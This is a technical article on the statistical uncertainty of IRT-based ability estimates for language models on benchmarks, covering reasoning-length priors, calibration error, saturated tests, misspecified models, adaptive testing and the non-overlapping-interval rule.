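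The first line is the probit model. In the second line, ω<sub>j</sub> is the average log-length for a model of speed zero, κ<sub>j</sub> is how strongly the length depends on speed, and λ<sub>j</sub> is the variance that speed does not explain. The third line is the prior, in which ρ is the correlation between ability and speed across the population of models. Length affects the ability estimate only through ρ, so if ρ is zero, the estimate depends on the answers alone.

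Xu and colleagues first estimate ρ and the item parameters from all the language models together. They then hold those values fixed and find the posterior mode of θ and τ for each language model.

They tested more than 80 open-source models on four sets of competition mathematics problems: MATH500 (500 questions), AMC23 (40), AIME24 (30) and AIME25 (30). They ran models with two kinds of prompt, one with a worked example, and counted the results as separate entries. After they removed entries with no correct answers, 138 remained. The estimated ρ was strongly negative on all four benchmarks, so models with higher ability tended to write longer chains. The estimate was closest to −1 on the hardest questions.

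### The precision formula

The intervals come from Theorem 2 in the paper, a version of posterior normality for ability and speed together. As the number of questions grows, the posterior distribution of the pair (θ, τ) approaches a two-dimensional normal distribution centered on the posterior mode. The theorem takes ρ and the item parameters as known. Xu and colleagues call the resulting ranges 95% asymptotic confidence intervals and treat intervals that do not overlap as showing a significant difference. They give the precision of the ability estimate as:

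$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2} + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{a_j^2\,\varphi_j^2}{\Phi_j(1-\Phi_j)}$$

The sum is the Fisher information from the answers to all J questions, as in any probit analysis, with φ<sub>j</sub> again the normal density. The first term comes from the prior. To see why, split the logarithm of the prior into two parts, leaving out a constant:

$$-\frac{(\theta-\rho\tau)^2}{2(1-\rho^2)} - \frac{\tau^2}{2}$$

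For a given speed τ, this is a normal prior for ability with mean ρτ and variance 1 − ρ². The first term of the precision formula is the inverse of that variance, so it measures how precisely speed alone would determine ability. The term is 1/0.36, or about 2.8, when ρ = −0.8, the value Xu and colleagues use in their main simulations. When ρ = 0, it is 1, the precision of the ordinary prior.

The prior also affects where the interval is centered. At the posterior mode, the slope of the log-likelihood equals (θ − ρτ)/(1 − ρ²), so the estimate shrinks towards ρτ instead of 0. A model that writes longer chains than expected has a negative speed τ. Because ρ is also negative, ρτ is positive and the long chains raise the estimated ability. For example, if ρ is −0.8 and τ is −1, the estimate shrinks towards 0.8.

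The formula slightly overstates the precision because it is a diagonal entry of the information matrix, which gives the precision of θ when τ is known exactly. In practice τ is an estimate too. To allow for that, one has to invert the whole matrix and take the variance of θ from the result. Writing S for the sum of κ<sub>j</sub>²/λ<sub>j</sub>, which is the information the lengths give about speed, this replaces the first term with

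$$\frac{1+S}{1+(1-\rho^2)S}$$

With no length data, S is zero and the term is 1. As S grows, the term approaches 1/(1 − ρ²). In Xu and colleagues' simulations, each question adds about 1 to S on average. With ρ = −0.8, the corrected term is then about 2.1 after five questions and 2.7 after 50, while the published formula gives 2.8. The difference between the two formulas is negligible on most benchmarks, especially once the answers contribute a lot of information.

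For the same reason, data on reasoning length narrow the interval very little on a long benchmark. The next table uses the published formula with ρ = −0.8, a discrimination of 0.75 and a 50% chance of success on every question.

| Questions | Standard error, answers only, no prior | With the ordinary prior | With length data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.305 | 0.292 | 0.272 |
| 50 | 0.236 | 0.230 | 0.220 |
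| 200 | 0.118 | 0.117 | 0.116 |
| 500 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.074 |

In this example, the length data make the interval narrower than it is with the ordinary prior, by about 7% with 30 questions and 0.5% with 500. About five extra questions would narrow it as much, however many questions the benchmark has. Xu and colleagues drew their chart of intervals for MATH500, the longest of their benchmarks and the one with the weakest correlation, so the length data probably had little effect on the widths of those intervals.

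### How length changed the ranking on AIME25

On a short benchmark, data on reasoning length can determine which model ranks first. Xu and colleagues compare three of Alibaba's Qwen models on the 30 questions of AIME25. The ranks in the table are among these three models only.

| Model | Correct | Average reasoning length (tokens) | Rank from answers alone | Rank with length data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
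| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 15 | 5,168 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 14 | 5,922 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | 3 | 3 |

The Instruct model overtook the Thinking model despite answering one fewer question correctly. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the Instruct model's longer reasoning. In the example with 30 questions, one more correct answer raises the estimated ability by about 0.09, as does lowering speed by about half a standard deviation. A modest difference in reasoning length can therefore outweigh one correct answer. The two analyses also estimated the item parameters separately, which may account for part of the change.

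Longer reasoning does not always put a model ahead. Qwen3-32B got as many questions right as the Instruct model and wrote 41% more on average, yet it stayed in third place. It already ranked below the Instruct model when the estimate used only answers, presumably because it succeeded on less discriminating questions, and its extra length did not make up the difference. Average length is also only a rough guide to the effect of length, because LaRT uses the logarithm of the length on each question and gives some questions more weight than others.

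Neither order is reliable. One correct answer is worth 0.09, only a third of the standard error of a single model's ability, 0.27. Xu and colleagues note that small changes in the ability estimates can change the ranks drastically, so they judge their method by its estimation accuracy instead of its rankings.

### What the narrower interval shows

A narrower interval supports a stronger claim only if the added information is relevant to that claim. The LaRT interval shows which abilities are plausible for a model given its answers and reasoning lengths, if length and ability are related in the same way for it as for the other models. There is good reason to use that relationship to predict how a new model will do on further questions, but it gives weaker support to a claim that one particular model is better than another, because part of the evidence is about other models.

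In LaRT, the length of a model's reasoning affects its estimated ability. Length does not change what ability means, as Xu and colleagues argue, because the chance of a correct answer still depends only on θ and the question. But suppose two models have the same true ability, and one is slower by one standard deviation. With the values used above, the slower model's estimate would be higher by 0.16 on average with 30 questions, and by only 0.01 with 500.

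The same bias affects how often the interval contains the true ability. The next table shows approximate coverage for models at different distances from ρτ, the ability that their speed predicts. It treats speed as known and the information as constant. With ρ = −0.8, the standard deviation of ability around this prediction is 0.6.

| True ability compared with the prediction from speed | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval, 30 questions |
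|---|---|
| Equal to it | 97% |
| 0.6 above (one standard deviation) | 95% |
| 1.2 above (two standard deviations) | 88% |
| 1.8 above (three standard deviations) | 75% |

Coverage averages 95% over the whole population, as it should for a credible interval. Coverage is poor for unusual models, such as a strong model that reasons briefly, whose ability LaRT tends to underestimate. A developer who has trained a model to reach correct answers with less reasoning could reasonably object to such an interval. With 500 questions, coverage for a model whose ability is two standard deviations above the prediction is back to about 94%.

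Xu and colleagues do not report coverage rates, which could confirm or refute this calculation. They used simulations to measure the average size of the estimation errors and the rank correlation between estimated and true values. With 50 questions and ρ = −0.8, LaRT had smaller errors than an analysis of the answers alone. This advantage shrank as ρ moved towards zero and as the number of questions rose from 20 to 200, as the precision formula predicts. LaRT also ranked abilities better when the data came from a logistic curve and a different distribution of lengths. All these simulations drew abilities and speeds from a population in which the two were correlated. Shrinkage reduces the average error in such a population even though it biases the estimates for unusual models, so a smaller average error does not show that the intervals are accurate for each model.

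Their best evidence from real models is a prediction test on the 100 questions in AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25. They estimated the item parameters from 100 of the 128 models in this test. They then estimated abilities from four fifths of the questions and predicted the answers to the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every fifth once. The mean absolute error was 0.183 for LaRT and 0.269 for the analysis that used only answers, and LaRT did better in all five rounds. This suggests that reasoning length helps predict whether a model will answer correctly.

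The result is harder to interpret as evidence about the intervals, because mean absolute error rewards overconfident predictions. If a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly, predicting 0.7 gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting 1 gives 0.30. The improvement is also much larger than a slightly more precise ability estimate would produce, so it probably reflects differences in the estimated item parameters as well.

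The assumption that one correlation applies to every model is also doubtful. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models reason at length on hard questions and still get them wrong, which would raise their estimated ability under LaRT. They also suggest that some weak models failed to produce a valid chain of thought on AIME25 and gave short, wrong answers. Such failures strengthen the correlation across the whole population, but they provide little evidence about whether longer reasoning indicates greater ability among the leading models. Among the three Qwen models, the one with the most correct answers had the shortest reasoning.

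The log-normal formula also doesn't account for the limit on output. Xu and colleagues stopped each response at 10,240 tokens, so any longer chain was recorded as if it had ended there. Qwen3-32B averaged 8,333 tokens on AIME25, so many of its responses were probably close to the limit or cut off by it.

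## What the usual standard error leaves out

The theorem behind the intervals of Xu and colleagues, like the derivation of 1/√I(θ̂), assumes that the item parameters are known, the test is long and the statistical model is correct. Leaderboards seldom meet all of these conditions. Some violations make the error bar too short, while others shift the estimate itself, which a longer bar does not correct.

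### Item parameters estimated from a few dozen models

Analysts have to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from other test-takers' answers, a step called calibration. Exam boards can calibrate on thousands of people, but benchmark analysts often have fewer than 150 models. Takayama and Shimizu point out that querying the same model repeatedly may reduce the noise in its answers but doesn't add independent test-takers.

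If a question seems harder than it is, models that answer it get too much credit. In the two-parameter model, small errors δb<sub>j</sub> in the difficulties and δa<sub>j</sub> in the discriminations move a model's estimated ability by about

$$\sum_{j}\frac{I_j(\theta)}{I(\theta)}\left[\delta b_j-\frac{\theta-b_j}{a_j}\,\delta a_j\right]$$

where I<sub>j</sub>(θ) is the information from question j. Each error counts in proportion to its question's share of the total information. Errors in discrimination matter more for a model whose ability is far from the questions' difficulty.

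Random errors in the estimated difficulties largely average out over many questions. Suppose n questions are all alike, their difficulties are the only unknown parameters, and each of N calibrating models provides information w about each difficulty. Each estimated difficulty then has a variance of 1/(Nw), and the average of n independent errors has a variance of 1/(nNw). The variance from the model's own answers is about 1/(nw), so calibration error increases the variance by about 1/N. With 100 calibrating models, A's standard error rises from 0.154 to 0.155.

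Estimating the discriminations as well raises the fraction added to the variance to roughly (1 + z²)/N, where z is how many standard deviations the model's ability is from the calibrating models' average. For a model three standard deviations above the average of 50 calibrating models, the variance rises by up to 20% and the standard error by up to 10%. This assumes that the calibrating models are independent, but many leaderboard entries are versions of the same base model, so 50 entries may provide much less information than 50 unrelated models.

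Calibration also correlates the errors of different models, because an error in a question's estimated difficulty affects every model that answered it. If A and B answered the same 200 similar questions, an error in the average difficulty shifts both ability estimates equally and leaves A's lead unchanged. If they answered different questions, each set has its own calibration error, and both errors affect the lead. An analyst who includes calibration error in each model's error bar therefore also needs the covariance between models to judge the difference between them correctly.

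#### How much it matters in practice

In *The Impact of Fallible Item Parameter Estimates on Latent Trait Recovery*, Cheng and Yuan (2010) derived a standard error that includes calibration error. Its square is the usual variance plus a term that depends on the covariance matrix of the estimated item parameters. They tested it in simulations with 40 questions from a national mathematics test. They calibrated the questions on one group of simulated examinees, then simulated the test for another group, with 200 examinees at each of nine ability levels. The table compares the actual scatter of the ability estimates with the average standard error from each formula.

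| True ability | Calibration group | Actual scatter | Usual standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 200 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 2,000 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The usual formula for the standard error works well in the middle of the scale but gives values 36% to 40% too small at abilities of 1.5 and 2. Calibration error explains little of this shortfall. Cutting the calibration group from 2,000 to 200 should multiply the variance from calibration by about ten, yet the scatter of the estimates at an ability of 2 did not change. The shortfall probably comes mostly from the test being too short and easy for the strongest examinees. Its hardest question had a difficulty of only 0.8, so many of them probably answered everything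 correctly, and Cheng and Yuan gave every perfect score an ability of 4. The correction was about equally large for both group sizes, so it must reflect more than calibration error. It uses the squared difference between each answer and its prediction in place of the predicted variance, which may account for some of the gain.

Calibration can fail much more badly with fewer test-takers. Xu and colleagues estimated the parameters of the 100 most informative MATH500 questions from progressively larger groups of models. They measured how far each group's discrimination estimates were from those based on all 140 models.

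| Calibrating models | Discrimination error, answers only | Discrimination error, with reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.8 | 3.9 |
| 75 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 125 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Between 50 and 125 models, the error in the first column fell by a factor of 46, while ordinary sampling error would fall by a factor of about 1.6. The drop is so large because some estimates grow towards infinity. If every model above a certain ability answers a question correctly and every model below it fails, the likelihood keeps rising as the discrimination increases. A question that nearly every model fails can also have an enormous estimated difficulty. The covariance formula is unreliable in these cases because it assumes that the errors are small. The errors with 100 and 125 models are also too low, since those models make up most of the 140 used to calculate the reference values.

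#### A bias that more questions do not remove

Random calibration errors also bias the estimated abilities, even if the difficulties are right on average. *Investigating the Impact of Uncertainty About Item Parameters on Ability Estimation* derives this bias for maximum likelihood and one of its alternatives. When only the difficulties contain error and the discriminations equal 1, the bias for similar questions is about (P − ½)σ<sub>b</sub>², where σ<sub>b</sub> is the standard error of a difficulty. These errors flatten the average curve, so the estimated ability must move further from the questions' difficulty to predict the same success rate.

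If a model has a 95% chance of success and the question difficulties were calibrated on about 20 models, σ<sub>b</sub> might be 0.5 and the bias 0.11. Adding questions shrinks the standard error but not this bias, and the two are equal at about 1,700 questions. When all models answer the same questions, the bias mostly stretches the ability scale without changing the models' order. It can change the order when models answer different sets of questions that were calibrated with different precision.

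#### Including calibration error

A practical way to account for uncertainty in the item parameters is to draw perhaps 100 plausible sets of them from their estimated joint distribution and re-estimate every model's ability with each set. The total variance of a model's estimated ability is then the variance of its estimates across the sets plus the average of their squared standard errors. Using the same draws for all the models preserves the dependence between their errors. A prior distribution on the items' discriminations prevents their estimates from becoming infinite.

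Leaderboard analysts usually calibrate the items on the same models they rank. Cheng and Yuan note that their formula then needs another covariance term, because a model's own answers affect both its estimated ability and the estimated item parameters. Takayama and Shimizu avoid the problem by treating the abilities and item parameters as a single list of unknowns. They calculate how much each question's data shift all the estimates, subject to the identification constraints, and combine these shifts into a covariance matrix. In their simulations, the resulting standard errors for the abilities closely matched the actual scatter of the estimates. Some of their comparisons on real data hold the item parameters fixed instead, and they say that those standard errors leave out calibration error.

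### Perfect scores and saturated benchmarks

The top models often answer nearly every question correctly, so their ability estimates depend on very few mistakes. On the 200 questions of the running example, a model with 199 correct answers has an estimated ability of 5.29 (standard error 1.00), and one with 197 has 4.18 (standard error 0.58). This gap of 1.11 is twice A's lead over B, but it comes from two questions, while A's lead comes from 24.

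Some questions no longer distinguish between any models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. They dropped 1,685 questions because every generative model gave the same answer, which was usually correct. Such questions raise the scores of all those models but give no evidence about how they rank.

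#### Only two pairs separated

In *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) studied uncertainty in PSN-IRT, a neural-network version of IRT, using data on 12 models and 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks. PSN-IRT gives each question a difficulty, a discrimination, a minimum chance of success (to allow for lucky guesses) and a maximum chance of success. Mandujano Reyes calculated the share of questions with almost no information (less than 0.0001) at five points in the distribution of the models' abilities.

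| Position among the 12 models | Ability | Almost no information, item parameters fixed | Almost no information, averaged over uncertain difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | −7.43 | 70.2% | 9.3% |
| 25th percentile | −1.64 | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 1.55 | 44.4% | 0.0% |
| 75th percentile | 3.47 | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| Strongest | 6.78 | 88.0% | 6.5% |

With the item parameters fixed, only about one question in eight provides any information about the strongest model. Averaging adds no answers to the data, but it lowers this share because a question's true difficulty may be closer to the model's ability than its estimated difficulty is.

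The 88% figure also depends on how the question parameters were estimated. Each question has four, estimated from the answers of at most 12 models, so the estimated curve can easily be too steep. With a discrimination of 5 and no floor or ceiling, the information a question provides falls below 0.0001 once a model's ability is 2.5 units from the question's difficulty. Part of the apparent saturation may therefore come from estimating the curves with so few models.

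Mandujano Reyes then used a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior distribution with a normal one centered on its peak. Only two of the 66 pairs of models had a probability above 95% that one model was better than the other. Every pair of neighboring models in the ranking had overlapping 95% credible intervals.

The other 64 pairs are not all practically tied. Nine pairs combine one of the three strongest models with one of the three weakest, and these pairs are at least 5.1 units apart. At most two of them are among the separated pairs, so the differences in the other seven must have posterior standard deviations above 3.1. If the errors are independent, this implies a standard error of about 2.2 for a typical model, which corresponds to a total information of 0.2, less than one well-chosen question normally provides. A shortage of answers cannot explain this much uncertainty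 in a dataset with 29,309 questions.

The width of the ability intervals probably comes from the approximation, which covers only the final layer of the neural network. Mandujano Reyes checked the approximation by comparing predicted probabilities with withheld answers and found an average discrepancy of 0.05 to 0.07. This does not show that the intervals have the right width, because it tests only the predictions. The final version also leaves out uncertainty about discrimination, varying only difficulty and ability, because letting both difficulty and discrimination vary made the predictions much worse, with discrepancies of 0.18 to 0.26.

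#### Estimates and intervals for extreme scores

Thomas Warm's weighted likelihood estimate reduces the bias of maximum likelihood on short tests and gives a finite ability for a perfect score. It adds a correction to the score equation:

$$\ell'(\theta)+\frac{J(\theta)}{2I(\theta)}=0,\qquad J(\theta)=\sum_j\frac{P_j'(\theta)P_j''(\theta)}{P_j(\theta)(1-P_j(\theta))}$$

Here P<sub>j</sub>″ is the second derivative of the chance of success. For the Rasch and two-parameter models, the solution also maximizes ℓ(θ) + ½ log I(θ). The added term is larger at abilities where the questions are more informative, so it makes extreme estimates less extreme. When all the questions are alike, the calculation adds half a correct answer and half a wrong answer to the model's results.

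Analysts can also replace the symmetric interval with a likelihood interval, which contains every ability whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. If the item parameters are uncertain, analysts refit them at each possible ability, which gives a profile-likelihood interval. The following table treats the item parameters as known.

| Correct answers | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Usual 95% interval | Warm's estimate | Likelihood interval |
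|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 of 200 | 0.847 | 0.545 to 1.150 | 0.843 | 0.550 to 1.156 |
| 21 of 30 | 0.847 | 0.07 to 1.63 | 0.817 | 0.10 to 1.68 |
| 30 of 30 | none | none | 4.11 | 2.72 upwards |

For a perfect score, the likelihood interval correctly has no upper limit, but its lower limit of 2.72 is too high. A model with that ability has a 93.8% chance of answering each question correctly and would get all 30 right about 15% of the time. An exact calculation sets the lower limit at the ability where a perfect score has a 2.5% probability. That ability is 2.03, which corresponds to a success rate of 88.4%. Warm's estimate of 4.11 is useful for placing the model on a chart, but a perfect score is also consistent with a much higher ability.

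An analyst can estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap by repeatedly drawing questions with replacement and re-estimating the abilities. Recalibrating the item parameters in each sample also includes some of their uncertainty. But if a model has a perfect score, its score is perfect in every sample, so the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty in the number of correct answers is zero. Simulating answers from Warm's estimate avoids this, but the spread of the simulated answers then depends on an ability that the data barely determine, so adding harder questions is a better solution.

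### When the statistical model is wrong

If the assumed curve is wrong or the answers depend on each other, we must treat the variance of the log-likelihood's slope and the expected curvature of the log-likelihood as separate quantities when deriving the standard error.

Let θ* be the ability at which the expected slope is zero. When the statistical model is correct, θ* is the true ability. When it is wrong, θ* is the value that the estimate approaches as the benchmark grows. The same straight-line approximation as before gives

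$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx\frac{\ell'(\theta^*)}{H},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{V}{H^2}$$

where H is the expected curvature and V is the variance of the slope. Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because, with several unknowns, V becomes a matrix between two copies of the inverse of H. If V equals H, the formula reduces to 1/H, the usual variance.

For a two-parameter model with known item parameters, H is Σa<sub>j</sub>²P<sub>j</sub>(1 − P<sub>j</sub>), and a simple estimate of V is Σa<sub>j</sub>²(R<sub>j</sub> − P<sub>j</sub>)². This estimate treats the questions as an independent sample, so when questions share a passage, analysts add up the residuals within each passage before squaring. Cheng and Yuan recommend a sandwich variance if the assumed response curve may be wrong.

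For model A, each of the 140 correct answers has a squared residual of 0.09, and each of the 60 wrong answers has a squared residual of 0.49. These add up to 42, which equals the Fisher information. The sandwich formula and the usual formula always give the same standard error when questions are identical and independent and answers are scored right or wrong. The two standard errors can differ when questions vary or scores can take intermediate values.

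#### Mixing probabilities with right-or-wrong answers

Takayama and Shimizu needed the sandwich variance because they combined right-or-wrong marks for some models with the probabilities that other models assigned to the correct option. Both can be used in the same log-likelihood if the formula correctly predicts the average of each kind of response, however the probabilities are distributed.

The usual standard error would be too large if each question were scored by the probability the model assigned to the correct option, because these probabilities vary less than right-or-wrong marks with the same average. Suppose the probabilities on A's 200 questions averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.25. H would still be 42, but V would be only 12.5. The standard error would be √12.5/42, or 0.084, compared with 0.154 from the usual formula.

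Adding data can increase the uncertainty of an ability estimate. When Takayama and Shimizu combined right-or-wrong answers with probabilities for 22 models tested on MMLU, the standard errors were larger than with probabilities alone. Their method gives each response equal weight, so the noisier right-or-wrong answers can make the estimate less precise.

The sandwich variance also doesn't correct for the two kinds of data measuring different things. Ability estimates for the 22 models tended to be higher when they were based on right-or-wrong answers than when they were based on probabilities. For example, a model that assigns 60% to the correct option on every question gets a perfect score if it always chooses its most probable option. Much of the discrepancy disappeared when Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities to right-or-wrong answers by treating the most probable option as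 the model's answer. Differences in prompts and model versions may explain the rest.

#### Two skills and one ability

If a benchmark measures several skills, θ* depends on how many questions test each skill. Suppose model D answers 80% of mathematics questions and 50% of coding questions correctly, while model E answers 60% and 75%. Suppose also that an analyst assumes one ability and equal difficulty for all the questions. The table shows the results when each model scores exactly these percentages.

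| 200 questions | D correct | E correct | D's estimated ability | E's estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 mathematics, 60 coding | 142 | 129 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 60 mathematics, 140 coding | 118 | 141 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

D leads whenever more than five ninths of the questions are about mathematics. With 2,000 questions in the same proportions, the usual 95% intervals would be 0.80 to 0.99 for D and 0.51 to 0.69 for E on the first mix, and 0.27 to 0.45 for D and 0.78 to 0.97 for E on the second. The two models' intervals don't overlap on either mix, but a different model leads on each. Each interval describes performance on its own mix reasonably well, but neither pair supports a claim that one model is better at everything.

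The two-parameter model does not solve this problem, because it tends to give the most weight to the questions most closely related to whatever skill dominates the benchmark. These weights may therefore differ from those a user of the language model would choose.

Land and Bikel found a moderate version of this pattern. They held the item parameters fixed and re-estimated each model's ability on 32 subsets of their benchmarks. Reward models, which developers train to judge other models' answers, did better than their own average on tests of preferences and worse on factual and mathematical questions. The shifts were typically 0.2 to 0.5, on a scale where the models' abilities had a standard deviation of about 1. Shifts this large can easily reverse the order of close competitors.

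Takayama and Shimizu fitted each MMLU subject separately to avoid combining different skills. They looked for further skills within a subject by examining the correlations between questions. In high school psychology, the strongest common pattern accounted for 64% of the variation, 12.7 times as much as the next. In abstract algebra, it accounted for 26%, only 1.7 times as much as the next. The assumption that a subject tests a single ability is therefore easier to defend for psychology. Weak correlations can also come from poor questions or a lack of capable models, so the algebra result does not prove that the subject requires several skills.

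When skills clearly differ, analysts can report a separate ability for each or fit a multidimensional model. If they want a single ranking, they need to state how they weight the skills and check whether other reasonable weights rank the same model first.

#### Faulty answer keys

An answer key that marks the wrong option as correct can penalize the best models. Land and Bikel searched for such errors by fitting two curves to each question. On the first curve, a very strong model would always match the key, and on the second, it never would. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

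A panel of language models then supplied reference labels, with GPT-5.4 combining the panel's judgments. According to these labels, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong answer key, excluding questions without a clear best answer. 81% of the flagged questions had either a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. The models may share the same mistakes, so these percentages are less certain than they would be if human experts had checked the questions.

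Wrong keys can also favor a model that has learned a benchmark's mistakes. On preference questions with suspected errors, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the faulty key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. On a test with ten such questions, an advantage of this size would add four points to the model's score, twice the difference between scores of 199 and 197.

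A two-parameter model reduces the damage from faulty questions by giving many of them low weight. The Rasch model cannot make this adjustment. Xu and colleagues found a small proportion of questions with discriminations near or below zero on all four of their mathematics benchmarks. In either case, correcting the answer key is better than widening the error bar, because mistakes in the key can systematically favor one model. Analysts should check the flagged questions without looking at which model would benefit.

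### Questions chosen adaptively

In adaptive testing, a computer uses a model's previous answers to choose the next question. If the item parameters are known, the usual formula for the standard error still holds in large samples, even though the choice of questions depends partly on luck.

Each question adds a<sub>j</sub>(R<sub>j</sub> − P<sub>j</sub>) to the slope of the log-likelihood. The computer chooses the question before it sees the answer, so at the true ability this term still has mean zero given all the previous answers. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances sum to the accumulated information. A central limit theorem for such sequences gives the same normal approximation as before if no single question dominates and the information grows at a reasonably predictable rate.

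Errors in estimated item parameters cause more trouble on an adaptive test than on a fixed one. The information a question provides depends on the square of its discrimination, so the computer tends to choose questions whose discrimination is overestimated. Suppose 1,000 questions all have a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.3. The 50 questions with the highest estimates would have an average estimated discrimination of 1.62. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, their calculated information would be about 2.6 times the true amount. A test that stops at a target standard error would then stop far too early.

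Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, review evidence that this process can also bias estimates of extreme abilities by 0.3 standard deviations or more. They compared several remedies in simulations. One corrects Warm's estimate for the bias from calibration error. Another is fully Bayesian and uses many plausible values of each item parameter, both to choose questions and to estimate ability. All the remedies reduced the bias and the average squared error, especially when calibration was poor, and the Bayesian method clearly did best.

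Mandujano Reyes found a similar problem when choosing a fixed subset of questions for all 12 language models. Abilities re-estimated from the 1,000 questions with the highest estimated information had a rank correlation of 0.657 with the full ranking. Averaging the information over uncertain difficulties raised this to 0.909, but selecting questions at random gave 0.992. The full ranking came from the same fitted parameters, so a random sample could recover it easily, but selecting questions by poorly estimated information was still clearly harmful in this experiment.

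Balkır and colleagues limit the danger by using one discrimination for all the questions, so the computer can't favor questions whose discrimination was overestimated. They extend adaptive testing to continuous scores, such as ratings of summaries, and keep the formula 1/√I for the standard error. Their method ranks several models at once and gives more questions to models with adjacent ranks whose order is still uncertain. It stops testing a pair once the estimated abilities and standard errors indicate their order with 95% confidence.

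The study estimated the item parameters from 17 models, each run at four temperature settings, and ranked four new models at a time. The method used about 2% of the full testing budget, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with the full results, 0.13 higher than random sampling. When the method declared a confident order, it agreed with the full results 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the method can save money when models differ noticeably, but weaker evidence of how often it would declare a winner between equally good models.

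The usual standard error may be accurate at any checkpoint fixed in advance, but it does not account for stopping an evaluation because of the results so far. Someone who applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of declaring a difference between two equal models. Checking after every question raises that chance further. To avoid this problem, an analyst can fix the number of questions beforehand, use a stricter threshold designed for repeated checks, or make the final comparison on an independent set of questions whose size does not depend on the results.

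## What it proves when two intervals do not overlap

Even when every standard error on a chart is accurate, the non-overlap rule still needs justification. Xu and colleagues, who chart 95% intervals for models tested on MATH500, justify it with the inequality √(sd₁² + sd₂²) ≤ sd₁ + sd₂. They conclude that if two intervals do not overlap, the model with the higher interval has greater ability on that benchmark at the 0.05 significance level. For example, they say that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 is better than Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B "with 95% confidence".

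If the analyst chose the two models in advance, the argument is sound, and it applies to more cases than the algebra seems to cover. But the non-overlap rule's false positive rate is usually far below the nominal 5%, so the rule misses many real differences.

### Why the rule works

Let s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> be the standard errors of two estimated abilities, with model 1 the higher. The lower end of its 95% interval lies above the upper end of model 2's when θ̂<sub>1</sub> − 1.96s<sub>1</sub> is greater than θ̂<sub>2</sub> + 1.96s<sub>2</sub>, which rearranges to

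$$\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2 > 1.96\,(s_1+s_2)$$

A direct test uses the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates, s<sub>D</sub>. The difference is significant at the 5% level when the estimates are more than 1.96s<sub>D</sub> apart. So if s<sub>D</sub> is never larger than s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>, the difference is always significant when the two intervals do not overlap.

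When the errors of the two estimates are independent, s<sub>D</sub> is √(s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>²). This is the length of the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, so it is less than s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>. Wright, Klein and Wieczorek (2019) prove the rule this way for independent estimates in *A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations*.

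The rule does not need independence. If the errors have a correlation of r, then

$$s_D^2 = s_1^2+s_2^2-2r\,s_1s_2 = (s_1+s_2)^2-2(1+r)\,s_1s_2$$

A correlation is never below −1, so the amount subtracted at the end is never negative, and s<sub>D</sub> is at most s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>.

The non-overlap rule is useful when nobody has published the correlation between the two estimates, because it wrongly declares a difference at most 5% of the time whatever the correlation is. Suppose two equally good models have equal standard errors and a correlation of −1, which happens when their ratings must add up to a fixed total. A direct test that wrongly assumes independence would declare a difference 17% of the time, while the non-overlap rule would do so 5% of the time. At this correlation the rule is identical to the correct direct test, so any lower threshold calculated from the two standard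 errors alone would exceed 5%.

### The size of the rule

If two models have equal ability and their errors are jointly normal, the estimated difference is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s<sub>D</sub>. The chance that the intervals fail to overlap is then

$$\text{size}=2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96\,(s_1+s_2)}{s_D}\right)\right]$$

*Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals* (Maghsoodloo and Huang, 2010) gives this formula for independent errors and evaluates it for several ratios of the standard errors. The table adds some cases with correlated errors.

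| Standard errors | Correlation | Size of the non-overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0.0056 |
| One twice the other | 0 | 0.0085 |
| One five times the other | 0 | 0.021 |
| One ten times the other | 0 | 0.032 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Equal | −0.5 | 0.024 |
| Equal | −1 | 0.05 |

With equal and independent errors, the rule gives a false positive in about one in 180 comparisons, compared with one in 20 for a 5% test. Among independent estimates, the rule is strictest when the standard errors are equal. When one standard error is much larger than the other, the smaller one adds little to either s<sub>D</sub> or the sum, so the rule is closer to the direct test. On the 200 questions of the running example, a model with 190 correct answers has a standard error about twice that of model A, so the second row applies.

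A positive correlation makes the rule even stricter, because an error that both models share cancels out of their difference but still widens both intervals. Ryan and Leadbetter (2002) point out in *On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means* that using separate intervals to compare positively correlated, paired measurements would be "exceedingly conservative".
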